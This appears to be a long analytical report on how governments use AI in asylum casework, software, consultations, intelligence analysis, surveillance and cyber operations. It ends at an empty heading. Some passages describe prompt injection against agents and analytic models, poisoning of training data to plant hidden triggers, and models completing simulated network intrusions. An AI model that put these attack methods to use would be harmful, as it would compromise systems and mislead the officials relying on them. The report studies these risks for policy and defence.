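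Specialists reviewed every summary in the pilot, and the Home Office removed nearly one in ten as too flawed to use, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. With the tool in regular use, Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The campaign group, which investigated the tools for six months, also reports that the error rate in those checks was higher than in the pilot, and that applicants still aren't told when AI has summarised their case.

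If one summary in ten contained a serious error, 1,000 out of 10,000 would be flawed, but experts would check only 30 and find about three of these. Caseworkers would have to catch the other 997 by going back to the transcripts, which takes up the time the tool is supposed to save. Open Rights Group campaigns against these tools, and its figures need independent confirmation. The Home Office could settle whether they are right by publishing the results of a larger random sample.

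Some staff may also use AI outside the approved tools. *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian outlet ZurZeit, quotes the British borders inspector as saying his team found improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters.

A rejected applicant can appeal, but the judge may also start from an AI summary. British immigration judges are allowed to use Copilot to outline cases and prepare timelines, but not to analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. If both summaries omit the same fact, the applicant's lawyer may be the only person likely to notice.

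### Writing and maintaining government software

A developer describes a change to a service, such as a benefits website, or starts typing the code. An AI assistant suggests the next lines, while an agent may edit several files and run the tests itself. The developer reviews the code before it goes live. A common danger is that the code passes the tests but mishandles an unusual case, such as a claimant with two part-time jobs. According to DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, British guidance requires developers to understand AI-assisted code and take responsibility for it as if they had written every line.

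In a British trial of coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025, users reported saving 56 minutes a day. Usage logs for GitHub Copilot, the main assistant in the trial, showed that developers accepted only 15.8% of the lines it suggested. Only 39% of the 424 survey respondents said they had put suggested code into their projects (Government Digital Service, *AI coding assistant trial*, 2025).

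The time savings are compatible with the low acceptance rate. Users attributed 21 of the 56 minutes to reviewing code or analysis and another 10 to learning, and a developer can learn from a suggestion without accepting it. But the trial didn't measure whether teams delivered more working software. It also predates the current coding agents, which can produce far more code for people to review. Automated tests can do part of the checking, but asylum casework has no such tests.

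### Drafting rules and analysing consultations

After a ministry consults the public on a draft regulation, a model can sort the comments and summarise each group of objections. Officials then read a sample of the comments, correct the categories and use the results to revise the rule. Japan's Gennai system already sorts comments this way, according to The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*.

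Rereading a random sample catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose five of 10,000 commenters point out that the regulation conflicts with another law, and the model files their comments under general complaints. An official who rereads 200 comments at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the five. Yet these may be the comments the ministry most needs to read, since one sound legal objection can matter more than a thousand copies of a campaign letter. Officials could reduce the risk by also asking the model for unusual comments and reading those in full.

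To draft the rule, the model needs the parent law, the existing regulations and a description of the policy. It can find overlapping requirements or propose a clause. Lawyers then check the clause before a minister approves it, because it may sound right but go beyond what the parent law allows. Legal and policy staff were among those who found Copilot less suitable in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, and one said every word of a legal text has to be right.

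Virginia has used AI agents to scan its regulatory documents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* links this work to permit times almost 80% shorter and annual savings of more than $1.4 billion. These results also depend on which rules officials decide to change, so they don't measure how accurately the agents read the documents.

### Agents in Japan and a chatbot in South Korea

On 20 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began rolling out an agent on Gennai, its AI platform for government staff. An official can upload a recording of a meeting, and the agent prepares and translates the minutes without further instructions. A second tool, planned for around December, would let staff without programming skills build prototype web applications, with the agent working through dozens or hundreds of steps. Experienced officials will be able to turn their procedures and criteria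 into reusable instructions for agents in other ministries.

A 53-page safety standard requires people to check the AI's outputs, according to Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026). It also warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Japan's Digital Agency plans to publish the software in early 2027 for anyone to reuse, so other governments could copy it.

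These announcements cover access and rules. Not all 180,000 officials use the agents, and the agency is still studying whether the platform is worth its cost before deciding on full use from fiscal 2027. It has a good baseline for one task, drafting answers to parliamentary questions, because a survey found that ministries took an average of seven hours and 16 minutes per answer in early 2025. The agency hopes to start testing a drafting tool by the end of 2026 and could repeat the survey afterwards, though it would also need to compare the quality of the answers.

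South Korea's pilot of a government chatbot, AI Government24, handled 30 million conversations between 9 March and 20 June 2026, according to ministry data in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant. Of its users, 54.9% chose a service that the chatbot had recommended and went on to the application. That is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but it doesn't show how many applicants qualified. In January 2026, Britain announced a similar project, a Claude-based assistant for jobseekers on its GOV.UK website. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* describes it as a plan for a limited rollout.

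### When too few people are left to check

All these uses need officials with the time and knowledge to catch mistakes. From January to late November 2025, the US federal government lost about 317,000 employees and hired roughly 68,000, according to its personnel director (quoted in IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*).

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said on 21 October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and report back afterwards. He would let agents run without a human in the loop only if they had minimal access rights and the agency had analysed its networks, managed the risks and set up a buffer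 zone between its systems and the outside.

Those safeguards can limit the damage an agent does to a network, but they don't show whether it has misread a farmer's application for aid. An agent may wrongly reject the application while using only its authorized access, in which case security monitoring would show nothing unusual. Rojas was speaking about IT, and his remarks don't show that the department has stopped checking decisions about farmers. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

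Staff cuts can remove more working time than AI saves. Suppose ten caseworkers each decide seven cases a day, spending an hour on each. With AI, a case takes 40 minutes, including a proper check, so seven people can handle all 70 cases. If the office keeps only five, they have 30 minutes per case. They can let a backlog build up or spend less time checking, and managers can see a backlog more easily than a skipped check.

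People may check too little even without such pressure. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment outside government in which 60% to 70% of participants who used an AI assistant submitted a full copy of its text. Some may have read it carefully first, but many probably didn't. New caseworkers may also not know enough to notice what a summary has left out. In the British asylum service, 42.2% of decision-makers left each year, typically after about 11 months, according to the inspector's findings relayed by therandomarchivist in *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a blog hostile to the system.

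An agency without enough staff to check every decision could have people review all refusals and a random sample of approvals. If a tenth of approvals were wrong, a sample of 400 would usually be enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, even if the agency approved a million cases a year. Mistakes outside the sample would go uncorrected, but the agency could tell whether it was safe to leave approvals to the AI system.

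## Intelligence analysis and surveillance

For decades, intelligence agencies have collected far more than their staff can read. "Volume has always been a problem," says David Imbordino, who heads the Cybersecurity Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic eavesdropping service. He expects AI to get analysts to the useful material faster, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade site for government contractors. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has the same problem as it launches more satellites.

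### From an intercepted message to a report

*AI and expertise*, by an American counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate. An agency collects information that policymakers can't collect themselves, then makes sense of it. Language models mostly help with the second job. People and sensors still do the collecting, such as recruiting sources, photographing missile sites and intercepting calls.

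Suppose an agency has intercepted the messages of a foreign shipping firm and wants to know whether the firm is moving missile parts. A model could help at six points.

| Step | What goes into the model | What comes out | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Messages in Korean, with slang and abbreviations | English text | A code word becomes an ordinary noun |
| Triage | The day's messages and a description of what matters | A short list, most relevant first | The key message ranks too low for anyone to read |
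| Linking records | Messages, port logs, company registers and payments | Names that may belong to the same person or firm | Two people with the same name become one |
| Drafting | The chosen messages and earlier reports | A draft report with references | A guess appears as a fact |
| Challenging a judgment | The draft and the evidence behind it | Other explanations and missing evidence | The model gives way when the analyst insists |
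| Forecasting | A precise question with a date | A probability and the reasons for it | An exact number rests on thin evidence |

Governments used software for some intelligence analysis before language models existed. In 2019, the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used AI to search unclassified data for companies and people involved in smuggling Chinese fentanyl.

A model could change triage more than any other part of intelligence work. Suppose an agency intercepts ten million messages a day, each 200 words long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day can read 450 messages, so reading them all would take about 22,000 people. The whole NSA has an estimated 30,000 or more employees, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). At an assumed price of $1.50 per million words, a model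 could read the same messages for $3,000 a day.

The model would make mistakes, but it could still be very useful. If 1,000 of the messages matter, and the model flags 95% of those and mistakenly flags 1% of the rest, analysts receive about 101,000 messages. Fewer than one in a hundred of these matters, but 224 people can read them all and find 950 of the 1,000. If they read messages at random instead, they would find about ten. Real agencies already filter by keyword and phone number, so the gain would be smaller in practice. A model's main advantage over a keyword search is that it can recognise a missile part from a description that never names it.

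The 50 messages the model missed are among 9.9 million others that it rejected. As with rare objections in a public consultation, a random sample would probably contain none of them. An agency could plant messages it knows to be relevant and count how many the model flags, but this would measure the error rate only for the kinds of message the testers thought of.

### What agencies use and what they have announced

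The 18 American intelligence agencies use Osiris, a generative AI platform that the CIA built to summarise large amounts of publicly available material, according to ExecutiveBiz. The DIA has put a language model called ChatDIA on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret network. The NSA has given its staff a desktop tool called Ask Mary and has used Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's ban on the company, according to a press report cited in RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026).

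The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) calls the report the first of its kind. The announcement is evidence that the CIA can automate every step of producing a report, though the result could still be poor.

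Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all the CIA's analysis software within two years. They would draft text, check findings and look for trends while people made the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Within ten years, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. He has said that AI won't do analysts' thinking for them, but this will be harder to guarantee once an officer supervises many agents and reads only their conclusions.

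The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including some for translation and data processing. The FBI has 139 use cases, and an internal board reviews the risk of each one, according to ExecutiveGov. The two figures aren't comparable, and like the civilian inventories they are weak evidence of how much staff use the tools. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, has set up a task force to measure the return on its spending on AI tools. There is little public evidence that any of these systems improves intelligence. In the trial at the Irish central bank, AI hurt performance when staff had to gather facts from throughout a document. That is a reason for caution, though the trial used a 2024 model.

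The agencies are also reorganising. The NSA is creating five "mission centers", for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that the centres will replace existing directorates and should be fully working by January 2027. Infobae's sources left open whether the centres would replace the old divisions or sit alongside them. The DIA is building an agency-wide platform through a 90-day project, and is giving ChatDIA a standard connection to outside software so that AI agents can use it.

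Officials cite rivalry with other states as one reason to adopt AI quickly. Ellis called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

There is less evidence from other countries. The heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wrote in a joint article in September 2024 that both agencies were using generative AI to summarise material and find key information. The AI forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Recorded Future described a patent application from China's Academy of Military Science for a model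 trained on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepts and satellite images. The application and ChatBIT, the academy's earlier tool for military questions, show what Chinese researchers want to build, but it is unclear whether Chinese analysts use such tools.

### Can AI forecast as well as experts?

Governments often want intelligence agencies to estimate what will happen next. Public forecasting competitions are the best test of how well AI does this, because entrants must answer before the outcome is known.

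An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model with added software that makes it search for evidence, divide the question into parts and combine several answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one from the company FutureSearch for the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it produced an estimate of 7%, with reasons that included the number of viruses that cause colds and the years that drug trials take.

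On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, and the Cup included questions about the oil price and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, the human entrants may not have been the world's best forecasters, and the forecasts extended only about four months ahead.

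Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, using the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score below zero means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages.

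| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

At a score of −20, the bot team typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At the summer score of −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the professional team could still be several points better or worse than the bot team. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

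A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

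Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both limitations are real. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

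In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested this suspicion on 527 forecasters in ForecastBench. After a correction for the number of tests, none reliably beat the market price it was given. The median superforecaster didn't either. The copying problem therefore weakens the claim that AI has independent judgment, but it doesn't show that people have more of it. Together, the Metaculus and ForecastBench results suggest that the best AI systems and expert forecasters are roughly equal on short-range public questions.

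### How intelligence questions differ

Much of AI's advantage in forecasting public questions comes from reading widely. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes how its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Reading more helps less when the decisive fact isn't written anywhere the model can look. An agency that wants to know whether a rival has moved warheads to a particular base has no market price to copy, and may have two intercepts and a blurred photograph to work from while the rival tries to hide the answer.

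Agencies would also struggle to measure how good the forecasts are. Metaculus can score an answer within months, but a government may not learn for decades whether a rival's leader seriously considered an invasion. An accurate warning can also look wrong afterwards, if it removes the element of surprise and the rival cancels its attack.

Testing a model on past crises has a different problem, because its training data may include how they ended. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment in which telling models to answer as if they had no information about the outcome left a 52% gap in accuracy compared with models that really had none. An agency could avoid this by using a model trained before the crisis, but then it would be testing an old model.

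Decision-makers often ask conditional questions, such as how sanctions would change the chance of an invasion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still consider them worse than top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, invasions may be more common after sanctions because governments impose sanctions when they already expect an invasion. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute plan to study this problem in a computer strategy game, where they can replay the same history with one decision changed.

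Rare events are also difficult because good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened before, which works poorly when there are few precedents. Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year at only 5%. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures.

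AI forecasts may still be useful to an agency because they are cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If each forecast cost $3, an agency could update 5,000 of them every day for $15,000. Most would barely change, but if the estimated chance of a coup jumped overnight from 4% to 15%, an analyst would have a reason to look at the evidence, even without trusting either number.

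A lead in forecasting methods probably wouldn't last. One man in Texas won the Metaculus Cup after spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary frontier models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Secret evidence that rivals lacked would give a state a longer-lasting advantage, and getting it depends on the state's ability to collect intelligence.

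### Will AI shorten the life of secrets?

OpenAI's paper on AI and national power raises the larger possibility that a state could work out a rival's secrets without stealing them. Pruet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of secret. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet decided about a war plan. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, such as a method that makes a weapon work.

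A government keeps its decisions secret by guarding the room where they are made and by being hard to predict. Guards don't help if a model can predict a decision from speeches, troop movements and the ministers' past behaviour. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, AI might closely approximate a private discussion that nobody had recorded or leaked. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber adviser whom they interviewed, worries that enemies will find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate.

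Technological secrets are vulnerable because others can discover the same things independently. In the early 1970s, Britain's eavesdropping agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but academics in the United States made it independently and published it a few years later. A sufficiently capable AI could discover other secrets this way, including some that the United States intends to protect for 50 or 75 years, or indefinitely.

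The argument is stronger for technological secrets, because a state can test an inferred formula in a laboratory. An inference about a cabinet decision remains a probability. If a model estimates a 70% chance that a rival has decided to blockade an island, a president would still badly want the minutes of the meeting, and the rival could change its mind the next day. Even with the right formula, though, building a weapon can take years of engineering and require rare materials.

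Pruet and colleagues add that old secrets could become easier to discover while new ones became harder to detect. For example, a research programme inside a small data centre has no test range for a satellite to photograph. A government might then lose confidence both in its own secrecy and in its knowledge of its rivals' secrets. That could push it to act early, since it would have to guess how far ahead a rival was.

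States also store material that they can't yet use. Officials already worry that rivals are saving encrypted messages to decrypt later with a quantum computer. Agencies also hold unencrypted messages that they intercepted years ago and never had time to read. A country whose AI models are a year behind could go through such an archive a year later than its rival, and much of it would still be valuable. A lead in model quality therefore matters most for secrets that soon lose their value, such as a convoy's route, and little for those that may stay sensitive for decades, such as a spy's identity or a submarine's design.

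### Deception and poisoned sources

A target that expects a model to read its messages can write them to mislead the model. Intelligence services were vulnerable to planted lies long before AI. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American secretary of state repeated his claims in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003. An accurate AI summary of Curveball's interviews would have repeated the same false claims. A model might also count several reports that trace back to one source as independent confirmation, unless the agency records where each claim came from.

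AI makes false intelligence easier to produce as well as to process. A ministry could generate thousands of false memos about a troop movement, with consistent names and dates, and let a rival steal them. If the memos all supported the same false plan, the rival's model might assign it high confidence, whereas contradictions between them would at least show that something was wrong. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model rank a message as unimportant.

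Public sources are easy to poison because anyone can publish. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. The network had published millions of articles in a year, many with few readers. The models have changed since then, but tools such as Osiris still depend on the quality of the public material they summarise.

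Attackers can also poison a model's training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. The experiment showed that the number of documents an attacker needs may stay small even as the training data grows. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment didn't show that an enemy could make a model hide evidence about missiles.

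An AI system could also detect deception by comparing far more records than a person can. For example, it might notice that memos describe a division moving by rail on a day when satellite images show empty tracks. This favors the side with a source the other can't manipulate, such as a human spy or a satellite. Nobody has published a good test of AI analysis against a determined government deceiver, and Pruet and colleagues list performance under deception among their open questions. Agencies have reason to keep human sources and to be suspicious when documents all agree. The same triage errors are more dangerous if a military uses the results to select targets.

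### Reading a whole population

The process that finds a missile shipment in foreign messages can also find critics of the government in domestic ones. An official changes the input to citizens' messages and purchases, and rewrites the description of what to look for. Mass surveillance applies this process to a whole population, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

The cost of employing people used to limit surveillance. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, because following someone for a long time was difficult and expensive. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, couldn't read everything even though in 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees, about one for every 180 people in the country, as well as many informers.

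In a country of 50 million adults who each write or speak 2,000 words a day in messages and calls, reading transcripts of everything would take 1.1 million officials at the reading speed used above. At $1.50 per million words, a model could do it for $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year. The price is an assumption, and collecting and transcribing the calls would add to the cost. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, many governments could afford it.

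End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, would block much of a government's collection of messages unless it could get into people's phones. The government could still collect location and payment data. Automating surveillance also removes officials who could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, which adds to fears that a leader could use AI to seize power.

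Errors have different consequences at home. If 5,000 of the 50 million were planning political violence, and the model again caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 4,750 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Investigating each case properly would overwhelm a police force. But a government that wanted to frighten its critics might accept the errors, because people who can't tell what will get them flagged may avoid anything that could.

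### What American law allows with purchased data

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. American agencies have argued that *Carpenter* doesn't stop them from buying what a private customer could buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden this in 2021, and disclosed that its staff had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. In letters that Wyden published in 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of some Americans' internet traffic, though not the content of their messages.

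Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned about these purchases in a report declassified in 2023. They found that commercial data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as information that agencies once had to collect by targeting a particular person. Executive orders and internal procedures restrict how intelligence agencies search and keep information about Americans, but the executive branch can change them without Congress. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many purchases, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. In Britain, a statute generally requires intelligence agencies to get a warrant, approved by a minister and a judicial commissioner, to keep datasets mostly about people of no interest to them, though a 2024 law relaxed the rules for less private data.

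The DIA searched its data five times in two and a half years, which suggests that it used the data sparingly. A model could search it continuously, identifying a phone's owner from the address where it spends each night, then tracing that person's visits to a clinic, a church and a protest. Each record might be legal to buy, but together they reveal what an agency would once have needed a warrant and a surveillance team to learn. A contract for "all lawful uses" could therefore permit mass surveillance, so Anthropic's refusal to allow it rules out uses that existing law doesn't. The June 2026 memorandum bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance, so it doesn't settle whether agencies may use AI to analyze purchased data in this way either.

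### What is documented in China

The best evidence of automated surveillance in China comes from Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analysed the phone app that police there used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined checkpoint records, personal details and other data, and flagged people for officers to investigate. It treated behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious.

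A leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. The operation predated modern language models and needed many officers to enter data and visit homes. The government's willingness to detain people on weak evidence mattered more than the quality of the software.

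There is some evidence of interest in using language models for similar work. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Users of these accounts had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media, and one had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI competes with Chinese companies and has a reason to publicise such cases. The requests also don't show that anyone built the systems.

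A government can monitor its own people without having a better model than its rivals. A year-old open-weight model can sort messages by topic, and no foreign supplier would be able to detect or block its use. Restricting exports of the newest models would therefore do little to prevent this surveillance, although a shortage of chips could limit how many people a government can monitor at once.

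## Cyber operations

An agency that can't read a message in transit can try to break into the computer that stores it. Governments want AI to help them break into computers for espionage or sabotage. They also want it to help prevent break-ins by finding and repairing software flaws and monitoring their own networks.

Fixing software flaws and exploiting them draw on the same skill, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges. A model that understands a program well enough to find a flaw may be able to correct it or show an intruder how to use it. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, used four of them. Other operations depend more on waiting undetected inside a network. American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese state-sponsored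 group had entered energy, water and transport networks in the United States so that it could disrupt them in a crisis, and had used legitimate accounts to stay hidden.

### Two simulated networks

The best public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators group the steps into nine milestones to record how far each attempt gets, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

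In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

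AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy is better protected than The Last Ones and has no deliberately planted way in. The agent has to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research department's computers. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would obtain them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had obtained the credentials in every completed run.

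| Network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count for GPT-5.5 of two successes out of ten.

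Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so chance could explain the gap between the two versions of Mythos. Even a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 could have a true rate of 78%. But the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is much too large to be luck.

The runs were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs. A state with enough inference compute and a model without safeguards could attempt attacks on many more targets than it could when each one required a skilled team.

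### How fast the models are improving

AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. It uses the results to estimate an 80% time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes. If D is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/D)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that its measure of autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they began a faster trend.

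Only six of the tasks behind these estimates take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can't show where its limit lies. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The models would have done better with more than the 2.5 million tokens AISI allowed per task, a limit it set to keep the results comparable over time.

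### OpenAI's Critical level

Under its Preparedness Framework, a scale for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. It now rates both Astra models Critical, the first to reach that level, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

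An outside evaluation was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as "hardened". Irregular also tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. An intruder needs to both break in and stay hidden on a well-run network, and the model improved at the first but hardly at the second.

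### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked many ordinary defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched the alerts or responded to them. Active defenders matter because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. Neither simulation measured the chance of detection at each step, but as an illustration, if each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting an attentive team, an intruder would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, the intruder would get through unnoticed 72% of the time.

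Other features made Zero Energy easier than intended. A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no passwords. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public versions, so the exercise was a fair test of what a state with its own copy could do, but a poor guide to the abilities of an ordinary customer.

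The simulation may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks the newest models may already be able to break into some British organisations on their own, but he doesn't take the test as proof that they can defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. A skilled person directing the agent could also improve on these results. AISI did not test that combination, though an intelligence agency would probably use it.

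### What states have done so far

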